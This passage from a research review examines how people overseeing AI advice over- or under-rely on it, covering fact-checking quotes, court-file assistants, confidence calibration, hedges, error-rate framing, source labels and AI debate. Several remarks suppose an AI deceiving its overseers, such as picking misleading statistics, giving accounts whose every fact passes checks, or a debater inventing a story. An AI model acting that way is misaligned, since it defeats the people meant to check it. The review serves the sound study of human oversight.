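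An early trial run suggests that the documents mattered a lot. When the researchers asked people whether each claim was true, with no time limit, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then added the time limit and asked people whether to use the AI's verdict. If the evidence is short enough to read in full, an overseer may not need the AI's opinion.

Checking a document against a claim also doesn't show whether the document is reliable. The researchers had removed the sources' names and told participants to treat the sources as reasonably reliable. Some participants looked for other clues and trusted documents more when they contained statistics. An AI could exploit this by selecting impressive but misleading figures.

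### Quotes without the AI's verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, did include groups given no evidence. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Developers use such ratings to train and test their models. An AI fact-checker broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual people without help judged 75.1% correctly.

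On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, its accuracy was only 60.5%. People did better on these, so the researchers wanted to know what help to give them. They divided participants into ten groups, averaging 72 people, and showed each group a different part of the AI's work or none of it.

Search results with selected quotes were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Neither group saw the AI's verdict, so in the table, accepting the AI's advice means giving the same rating as that verdict.

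| | No help | Search results and quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI's verdict was right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| Correct when the AI's verdict was wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| Acceptance threshold, c | −0.13 | −0.23 |

The quotes helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Discrimination rose substantially, and the threshold moved only a little. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were correct 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out, as they did for the explanations Bansal and colleagues tested in 2021.

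Showing the AI's confidence alongside its reasoning and verdicts did not prevent this harm. Verdicts shown with confidence but no reasoning also caused overreliance, while wrong verdicts shown alone had no statistically clear effect.

Search results without selected quotes had no clear effect, which suggests that people benefited from having the AI find the relevant passage. An AI can find the right passage and then misinterpret it, so the quotes could be useful even when the AI's verdict was wrong. Showing the quotes without the verdict avoids passing on that misinterpretation.

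The researchers then let the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and took a majority vote of people with quotes on the rest. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the people had no quotes. But many of the people with quotes had taken part before. In a later round, the combination reached 90.3% with practised people who had no quotes, so practice may explain much of the improvement.

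In that later round, quotes no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that the right form of help changes as people become more skilled. One possible explanation, based on the cost model, is that practised people find and judge evidence so quickly that the AI saves them little effort. Their judgment has also improved, so they lose more when a wrong verdict sways them.

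A follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), tested other kinds of help on a wider range of tasks. In one part, an AI split difficult questions into smaller ones, answered them and asked people about those where it was unsure. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and 10 points on questions that required web searches, though each figure is based on at most 30 questions. It didn't improve accuracy in detecting deception. The smaller questions covered what a conversation was about, which Xu and colleagues suggest didn't help people judge whether the AI in it was acting deceptively.

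That failure could also occur when people oversee AI systems. A person can check quoted facts one at a time, but every fact in a deceptive account may pass the check.

### Court files with the passage highlighted

Court review is a promising setting for this approach because most of the relevant facts are in the file. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. In debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond only 6% of the time, so usually no one on the other side points out errors. The court's staff review up to 30,000 requests for default judgments a year and spend about four minutes on each, though the average file is 55 pages long.

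In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that the court should have refused judgment in 4% of the cases because of serious defects, awarded less in 10% and required corrections first in 32%. They then worked with judges and staff from the court to build an AI assistant to help reviewers find such problems.

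The assistant breaks each legal requirement into narrow questions, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment. Under each question, the screen shows:

- a recommendation of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied"
- a short explanation with numbered citations
- the quotes or tables behind it, with the document and page
- a link that opens the original page, usually with the passage highlighted in blue
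- a space for the reviewer's own answer

The assistant extracts quotes from the file, searches for them in the original documents and discards any it can't find. It writes the recommendation and explanation only after this check. A reviewer can therefore trust that a quote is in the file, but still has to judge whether it answers the question and whether another page contradicts it.

The trial participants were 66 law students, not court staff. After 80 minutes of training, each reviewed 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes per case. Those with the assistant assessed 93.7% of requirements correctly on average, compared with 88.4% for those without it, and worked about 26% faster. The biggest improvements came on questions that required searching many pages, such as the balance of the debt, where errors fell by 62%.

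The assistant alone was right about 92.7% of the time, so a student who accepted everything would have done nearly as well. But Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of its mistakes, though they don't give an exact share. If the students caught at least half, then given the accuracy figures, they accepted at most about 97% of the correct recommendations, which gives a d′ of roughly 1.9 or more. That is far higher than in the fact-checking experiments, though the questions were also easier to answer from the file.

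In the most serious category, students with the assistant also rejected more of the cases that the court should have refused (9 of 11, compared with 8 for students without it) and accepted more of the sound ones (91%, compared with 82%). One extra rejection is weak evidence, but the students did not improve simply by approving more cases.

Students still relied on the assistant too much to some extent. When its recommendation was wrong, students who saw it tended to do worse than students without the assistant. The gains from accepting correct recommendations outweighed this loss. The trial did not measure how much the quotes contributed, because no group saw the recommendations without them.

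Citations also help reviewers confirm what a file contains more than what it lacks. A reviewer can check a cited payment date in seconds. But if the assistant reports that the file contains no proof of who owns the debt, no quote can prove that, and the reviewer may have to search all 55 pages. This is the same problem as the maze with no visible route, and in a court it affects the recommendations that would protect a defendant.

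Court staff have more experience than the students but less than half the time per case. Each check takes up a larger share of that time, so staff may open fewer of the highlighted pages. Time pressure would also make unaided review worse, which could increase the assistant's benefit. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court that may show which effect is larger.

### Whether laboratory tasks cause the overreliance

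One objection to much of this research is that the experiments themselves may produce overreliance. Participants typically work through a long series of small puzzles for a fixed payment and never meet anyone harmed by a mistake. In the cost model, they then lose almost nothing by missing an error, so hardly any check is worth the effort. The same people might be much more careful with a single decision that matters to them.

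The maze experiments give this objection some support. Participants in most of them received $4 however well they did, and overreliance fell when the researchers paid for correct answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found in early trials that small details, including the number of questions and whether the screen had a progress bar, changed the results.

The length of the series also makes their main result harder to interpret. Because large mazes took longer, participants who worked on them did only 15 in the final phase, while the others did 30 small and medium ones. The highlighted line may have helped only on large mazes because checking saved more effort there, or partly because people with fewer mazes were less tired. The researchers reply that participants didn't know how many mazes remained, but people can tire without knowing when a task will end. An experiment that randomly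 assigned people to short or long series of the same mazes could separate the two explanations.

But many overseers also make long series of similar decisions at work. A clerk with thousands of debt cases a year, or a rater paid to judge one sentence after another, has more in common with the maze participants than with someone making a single important choice. An experiment about these jobs ought to reproduce their fatigue and weak incentives.

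As in the experiments with doctors, the AI was wrong unusually often, on a fifth of the mazes and half of the fact-checking claims. At a 20% error rate, with the other numbers from the cost model unchanged, a check has a value of 16 points, so it is worthwhile even at an effort of 6. Laboratory studies may therefore make checking look more common than it is at work.

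## What people do with stated confidence, error rates and source labels

Overseers who can't check every answer have to choose which ones to check. To help them choose, many AI products show a confidence score, a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", or an overall error rate. Such a cue can point to errors only if it differs between right and wrong answers.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the advice is right. For example, 80% of the answers with a score of 80% should be correct. But a calibrated score can still be useless for finding errors. The table shows three possible scores for the AI from the worked example, which gets 80 of 100 answers right.

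| Type of score | Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80% on all 100 answers | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Varied | 96% on 50 answers | 48 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| | 64% on the other 50 | 32 | 18 | | |
| Inflated | 99% on 50 answers | 48 | 2 | 14.5 points | 0.75 |
| | 90% on the other 50 | 32 | 18 | | |

To find the calibration error, researchers group answers by their scores and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

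calibration error = sum over groups of [share of answers in the group × |average confidence − accuracy|]

For the inflated score, this is ½ × 3 + ½ × 26 = 14.5 percentage points. Here, the AUC (the measure used for the sepsis models) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

The constant score is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help an overseer find the 20 errors. The varied score is equally well calibrated and puts 18 of the 20 errors in one half of the answers. The inflated score is badly calibrated but sorts the answers just as well, so an overseer who had learned from experience that answers marked "90%" are often wrong could still use it.

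The model from the maze experiments shows how much checking effort the sorting saves. Suppose again that a check takes 6 points of effort and catches 80% of errors, and that a missed error loses 100 points. With the constant score, every answer is worth checking, and the overseer catches 16 errors for 600 points of effort. With the varied score, only the answers at 64% are worth checking, and the overseer catches about 14 errors for 300 points.

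A low confidence score is rarely a reason to reject an answer outright. On a yes-or-no question, an answer with a calibrated score of 64% is more likely to be right than wrong, so an overseer with no other information should accept it.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets of Miscalibration* (2026) argues that calibration should be a primary target for developers of language models. It also warns that the usual measure of calibration error misses many failures, especially when an AI agent must repeatedly decide whether to act, check its results or ask for help. For example, a model that gives every answer the same confidence score could have a calibration error of zero without distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones.

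### Hedges in words

Most chatbots show no confidence score, so users have to judge the AI's confidence from its wording, and they respond strongly to it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% with "I would answer it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Small changes in wording also had large effects, with reliance at 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's".

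Hedges placed at random, like the standing caveats discussed with hospital alerts, don't show which answers are wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested such hedges with 404 people recruited online, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot and presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Half of these answers were wrong.

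One group saw the answers without hedges. For each of the other two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was first-person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems"). Kim and colleagues hedged answers at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

| | No hedges | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges | No AI |
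|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% | 64.7% |
| Correct overall | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| Acceptance threshold, c | −0.82 | −0.73 | −0.67 | −0.20 |

(The percentages come from separate statistical models, so the overall figures are not exact averages of those above them. For people without AI, accepting the advice means giving the same answer as an AI they never saw.)

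People who saw first-person hedges were more accurate overall than those who saw none. Impersonal hedges produced a smaller gain, which could have been due to chance. The group without AI was at least as accurate as any other group. That group used an internet search for about 93% of its answers, compared with 19% in the group that saw the AI's answers without hedges.

The rise in d′ for first-person hedges is surprising, because a random hedge can't show anyone which answers are wrong. Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within that group helps explain it. On answers with a hedge, people were correct 89.2% of the time when the AI was right and 52.0% when it was wrong. On answers without one, the figures were 92.9% and 43.6%. The formulas give a d′ of about 1.3 in both cases, but a threshold of −0.81 without a hedge and −0.59 with one. The hedge on a particular answer therefore made people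 more reluctant to accept that answer, whether it was right or wrong, as a random hedge should.

The group was also better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the answers had no hedges, so the improvement must have another cause. Seeing some hedges may have made people check the whole system more carefully. They also said they were less willing to use it in future, which fits this explanation. But with about 90 to 100 people in each group and only eight questions, the groups may have differed by chance.

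Random hedges helped in this experiment partly because the AI was wrong so often. A first-person hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.7 points when the AI was right, so it would improve accuracy overall only if the AI were right less than about 70% of the time. For impersonal hedges, which had a larger effect on the answers they were attached to, that threshold is about 57%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, random hedging would make people less accurate unless it also made them more careful in general.

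Based on this experiment, Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person hedges. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) ran a similar experiment with a newer model in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* and did not find the same gain. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Half the answers were wrong. Some people saw no sign of uncertainty. Others saw one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or a red highlight on each word the model had generated with low confidence. None of the displays reliably improved people's accuracy.

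The word highlights made people agree with the AI more. One possible reason is that a word's probability measures how predictable the wording was, not whether the claim is true. A word in a true sentence can get a low probability just because a synonym would have fit equally well. A false sentence can consist entirely of predictable words, so a false answer may have few red words and look sound.

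The diagram led people to search the internet less and open fewer links, but not to agree with the AI more often. They seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking for themselves. This would be sensible if the scores separated right answers from wrong ones, but Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers for the quality of their scores, because models in real use are often confident when they are wrong. The three displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the experiment can't show that the level of detail caused the differences in how people responded. It also doesn't show how people respond to hedges from the most capable models of 2026.

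### How much of the model's doubt reaches the reader

A language model's internal confidence often carries better information about its errors than its answers convey. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared a model's internal confidence with people's confidence in its answers. Internal confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen answer, or to the claim that its answer was true. People saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, but not the probability, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

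The internal confidence of three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o) had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, compared with 0.59 or 0.60 for readers' estimates, which is not much better than guessing. On the bell-curve assumption, these correspond to a d′ of about 1.0 for the models and 0.3 for the readers. On multiple-choice questions, readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

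Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations in a second experiment. Each one opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", or a close variant, and gave long reasons, short reasons or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

Readers were more confident in an answer when its wording was surer. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. Written reasons had much the same effect on the used-car buyers.

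The researchers also estimated what would happen if the hedges matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where low internal confidence happened to come with a doubtful explanation, or high confidence with a confident one. Readers' estimates in this subset were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than estimates based on the models' usual explanations. A developer could therefore pass on more of the model's information by choosing wording that fits the internal score.

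However, the matched hedges did not improve people's final answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most participants knew little about the subjects and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They could learn from a hedge that an answer might be wrong, but not which answer was right. Someone who doubts an answer in a hospital or a court can usually look further or ask a colleague, so the same hedges might be more useful there.

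The benefit also depends on how much the model's confidence varies. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions so that the models' confidence ranged widely. If a newer model is almost equally confident about everything in its daily work, even perfectly worded statements of its confidence give people little information.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

An overseer who is unsure can also decline to decide. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to AI changes how often people do this, using five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could leave any of them unanswered.

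The AI was StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers chose questions that it nearly always got wrong. GPT-5.5 and other leading models often answered most of these questions correctly, so the experiments don't measure how accurate current AI is. People without AI declined to answer 36% of questions in the first experiment and 44% in the second, compared with 6% and 3% for people who could ask the AI.

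The later experiments added money for some people, who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined. The table shows the last two experiments, in which a reminder of these stakes appeared with every question.

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice on request, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
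| AI advice on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI advice always shown, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI advice always shown, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Out of 100 questions in the first row, people without AI got 28 right and 40 wrong and declined 32. People with AI got 11 right and 87 wrong and declined 2. Errors more than doubled, and they included questions that people would have got right on their own as well as ones they would have declined.

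One of the experiments asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Without AI or money, average confidence was 29.6 and people got 28% of the questions right, so the two matched closely. With AI but no money, average confidence was 75.9 and people got only 10% right. Adding money narrowed the gap slightly, with average confidence at 73.5 and 17% of answers right.

The money also led people to ask for advice somewhat less often. In the experiment with reminders, they asked on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when nothing was at stake. But they still declined far too rarely. With the advice always on the screen, they lost about 6.5 cents per question on average, while people without AI lost less than 1 cent and someone who declined every question would have lost nothing. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would do less to encourage declining when AI was available,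 but they found no sign of this.

They argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone who has usually found AI right about films has a fair reason to take its answer rather than say "I don't know". The effect of the financial incentive suggests, though, that some people had doubts they did not act on until a mistake cost them money.

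Because the advice was almost never right, the experiments can't show whether people became worse at telling right advice from wrong. A further experiment could use an AI that is usually right and sometimes answers "I don't know". If people then declined to answer mainly on the questions where the AI did, its admissions would be making them selectively cautious.

### The same error rate in different words

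People can make different choices when the same facts are described differently. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Some students read that one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% of them chose the certain option. Other students read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die for certain, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of these students chose the certain option.

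Statements of an AI's reliability use a simpler kind of framing, which describes one feature either positively or negatively. For example, people rate a medical treatment as more effective when they read that it has a "50% success rate" rather than a "50% failure rate". A developer can likewise describe the same AI on screen as right 9 times in 10 or wrong once in 10.

Few experiments have directly tested whether people respond differently to AI advice when its accuracy is stated as a success rate or as an error rate, and their results conflict. Vicente and Matute (2026) review two earlier ones in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. In a study by Lacson and colleagues, people searched for a letter among other letters with an automated aid, and their use of the aid depended on whether they read that it was 80% correct or 20% incorrect. In Kim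 and Song's study, which used a desert survival problem, participants accepted less of the AI's advice when they read about its performance than when they read nothing, but it made no difference whether they read "80% accuracy" or "a 20% error rate".

Vicente and Matute ran their own test with 175 university students, who acted as clinicians. The students sorted tissue images as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on whether most cells were dark or light. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 images, and its errors all went in the same direction. The students then sorted 25 more images alone. Before the first image, one group read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another read that it was right 80% of the time, and a third read nothing about its accuracy.

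Students who read about the AI's errors followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than those who read about its accuracy. They were also less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked alone. One explanation is that the word "wrong" prompts people to look for errors. People may also infer that someone who volunteers an error rate considers the errors worth worrying about.

The error rate was the same for every image, so it didn't indicate which suggestions were wrong. But the students could see the cells themselves, so any warning that made them look more carefully would have helped them find the errors. The same warning might help less if the overseer can't easily check the suggestion, as when a diagnosis depends on missing tests.

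In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can make errors and have biases also made students less likely to adopt the AI's bias. In a third, the warning gave some protection, but students with the biased AI still made more errors than students without it. Because people could do the task well alone, the AI was not worth using even with the warning.

In *Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024), people chose job candidates with the help of an AI tool that framed its recommendations, rather than its error rate, in positive or negative terms. The framing had no significant effect on their choices, but they agreed with the tool less often when it had human-like features.

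The size of the error rate can matter more than its wording. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read transcripts and tried to identify the real John or Jane Doe with advice from an AI that was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. The weakest AI made people less accurate than they would have been alone, until the researchers told them how rarely it was right. Knowing an AI's overall accuracy can stop people from accepting bad advice too readily, though it doesn't show them which advice is wrong.

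The message in that experiment gave the figure as both a count (one set in five) and a percentage (20%). There is little direct evidence on whether either form works better for AI advice. Studies of medical tests have found that people often reason better with counts when they have to combine an error rate with how common a disease is. Counts could therefore help with the hospital detector described earlier. "It finds 90% of cases and wrongly flags 9% of healthy patients" sounds like a recommendation, while "of every 98 alerts, 9 are real" lets readers see how far to believe an alert. Counts have less of an advantage for a plain accuracy figure, which doesn't have to be combined with anything.

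### Advice labelled as coming from an AI

A source label is an even simpler kind of framing, because it adds no figure. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested how such a label affects experienced overseers. They asked 1,339 teachers across Greece to review a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the right mark.

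The mark of 5 was always wrong. For some teachers, four of the five answers were correct and the student deserved 8, while for others only one was correct and the student deserved 2. The researchers also randomly assigned each teacher to read that either a colleague or an AI had given the mark. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

| | Mark labelled as a colleague's | Mark labelled as an AI's |
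|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh: average remaining error | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Mark too lenient: average remaining error | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

The teachers corrected overly harsh marks less when they believed the marks came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the remaining error was 0.30 points, or 22%, larger with the AI label than with the colleague label (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). The label made no clear difference when the mark was too lenient, but that estimate was much less precise (interval −0.63 to +0.41), so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

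The label had little influence compared with the mark itself. Even when teachers thought a colleague had made the error, they corrected only about half of a three-point mistake that the list in front of them revealed. Gaube and colleagues likewise found that wrong advice on chest X-rays misled physicians about as much when it was attributed to a radiologist as when it was attributed to an AI. Still, a difference of 0.3 points could decide whether a student near the pass mark passes, and the error would recur for every student the AI marked too harshly.

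The extra deference to harsh AI marks appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. But the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers, so these traits are a weak basis for choosing who should oversee an AI.

Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to a belief that a strict AI is a competent one. The evidence for this is doubtful. The teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying their choice. On average, they also rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, even when its mark was harsh.

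The experiment included only wrong marks, so it can't show whether teachers would also have left more of an AI's correct marks alone. If so, the label made them more accepting of harsh marks, whether or not the marks were correct. Either way, the list of correct answers contained all the information teachers needed, and the label added nothing about the exercise.

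## Judges shown the case for and the case against

In most of the experiments described so far, any reasons the AI gave supported its answer, and people had to think of objections themselves. Researchers have also tested several ways for a system to supply the objections.

In a contrastive explanation, one model argues that a claim is true, another argues that it is false, and the overseer reads the two arguments side by side. In a critique, a second model (or the same model in a separate run) reads a finished answer and lists its faults. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a human judge picks the winner.

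Contrastive explanations, critiques and debates differ mainly in whether anyone answers the arguments. The two halves of a contrastive explanation contain no replies to each other, so the overseer has to work out where they conflict. A critique gives arguments against the answer, but no defense of it if those arguments are mistaken. Debaters can both attack an answer and defend it. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so the debater with the right answer should usually win.

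### Arguments for and against from one model

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people recruited online to judge 20 claims each, half of them true, from a collection written to fool readers. Some people got no help, and others saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation from ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) or both. Another group saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim. ChatGPT based its one-sided explanations on the same passages, and their verdicts were right 78% of the time.

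| | No help | Passages | One-sided explanation | Arguments for both sides | Passages and one-sided explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 61% | 79% | 87% | 73% | 87% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% | 56% | 43% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Acceptance threshold, c | −0.15 | −0.35 | −0.76 | −0.23 | −0.65 |

(For people who did not see the AI's verdict, accepting its advice means giving the same answer.)

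Replacing the one-sided explanation with arguments for both sides raised accuracy by 21 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when the AI was right. People caught more errors because they had mostly stopped leaning towards the AI's answer, while d′ hardly changed. At these rates, arguments for both sides improve overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. For this AI, the rates imply that people were correct on about 69% of claims with arguments for both sides, compared with 74% with the one-sided explanation.

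People shown only the passages did about as well overall, at 73%, as people shown the one-sided explanation, and they overrelied far less. Jain and colleagues later found a similar advantage for evidence shown without a verdict. But people took 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages, compared with 1.0 with the explanation. Each group had only 16 people, so small differences in d′ are weak evidence.

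People who saw arguments for and against a claim most often chose the stronger argument, which leads to the right answer only if the correct side has the stronger argument. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. He ranked fifth, but ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated the false ranking and attributed it to Wikipedia.

In about a quarter of the cases, both arguments gave the same answer because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the other side, and that failure was a useful clue. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. A more capable model may argue smoothly for a false claim and leave no such clue.

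In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested arguments for both sides under more realistic conditions, in which people knew the AI was usually right. They gave 192 people four two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI's own answer was right on three of the four. Everyone could question an AI model freely, and half the participants first read arguments for both answers.

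Judges who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer and did better when it was wrong, but there was no reliable sign that they resisted wrong answers more than right ones. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other group and 75% for the model alone. However, their gain over their unaided first answers was not reliably larger than the other group's. The probabilities they gave for their answers were also less accurate than the other group's.

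In both experiments, the counterarguments mainly made people more cautious, which could still help those who trust an AI too much. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) develops this idea with a system that gives reasons against its own answer only when the user's trust is high.

### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a larger change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). In his design, called evaluative AI, the person chooses which options to examine and asks for the evidence for and against each. The system can rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to recommend one. For example, *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows which visible features in a skin image count for and against each diagnosis.

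The tool measures each feature by its weight of evidence, which in its usual form is:

weight of evidence = ln [P(feature if the diagnosis is right) ÷ P(feature if it is wrong)]

Suppose 60% of melanomas and 20% of other marks have an irregular border. The border then has a weight of ln 3, or +1.1, in favour of melanoma. If 10% of melanomas and 40% of other marks have an even colour, an even colour has a weight of −1.4. A mark with both features has a total of −0.3, slightly against melanoma, provided that the features are independent. (These percentages are invented.)

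Adding this total to the log odds of melanoma before the examination gives the log odds after it, which amount to a recommendation. The design leaves this last step to the doctor, who may know something the system does not. But the AI still supplies the evidence, and a doctor who accepts every weight without checking relies on the AI as much as one who accepts its recommendation.

Tests of this design have had conflicting results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that people made more accurate decisions when shown evidence for and against each option than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone. They also relied less on the AI, but underreliance was slightly higher than with a recommendation. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement, and its participants made little use of the evidence.

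In the unsuccessful test, people saw the evidence only if they asked for it. The model from the maze experiments would predict that people use evidence less when it takes extra effort to reach. This may explain the result, but the two studies also differed in other ways. If this explanation is right, Miller's emphasis on letting people choose what to see has a drawback, because those who most need the counterevidence may never ask for it.

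### Debates before a human judge

Debate experiments usually compare two opposed advisers with a single adviser who argues for one answer. Researchers assign the single adviser the right answer about half the time, and the judge doesn't know whether the assigned answer is right.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters, copies of GPT-4 Turbo, could read the story and quote from it. A program marked each quote that matched the text, and judges knew to trust only marked quotes. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with one adviser and 88% with a debate. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference.

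Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive and had other AI models judge them. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. This supports the idea behind debate, since greater persuasiveness helped the debater arguing for the right answer more than it helped the opponent.

But the conditions were favourable. The human judges had practised for weeks, and the researchers had kept the best 21 of 30. The marked quotes also gave judges facts that neither debater could invent. Khan and colleagues point out that without these quotes, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story.

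Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied questions on which people already had opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning either one GPT-4o adviser or two that argued opposite sides. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks.

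In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the 507 people in their experiments started with a false belief about the general topic.

| | Before or without help | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
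| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 | 61% (adviser group), 63% (debate group) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, science and technology | 51% (adviser group), 41% (debate group) | 49% | 58% |

Debate did better each time, but by the end of the 2026 experiment its judges were not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They had also started below 50%, so part of their gain may only reflect an unlucky start. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 90 people and the single-adviser group about 80. With groups that small, chance could easily explain the nine-point gap between their final scores.

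In the COVID-19 experiment, people ended up agreeing with a single adviser in 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of 0.67, barely above the 0.58 for the same people's first answers, while the threshold fell from about 0 to −0.66. The single adviser had therefore mostly made people more willing to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. A debate offers no single piece of advice to accept, but if judges favour neither side, d′ is twice the z of their accuracy. By that measure, d′ was 1.05 with debate, compared with 0.67 with a single adviser, so debate helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

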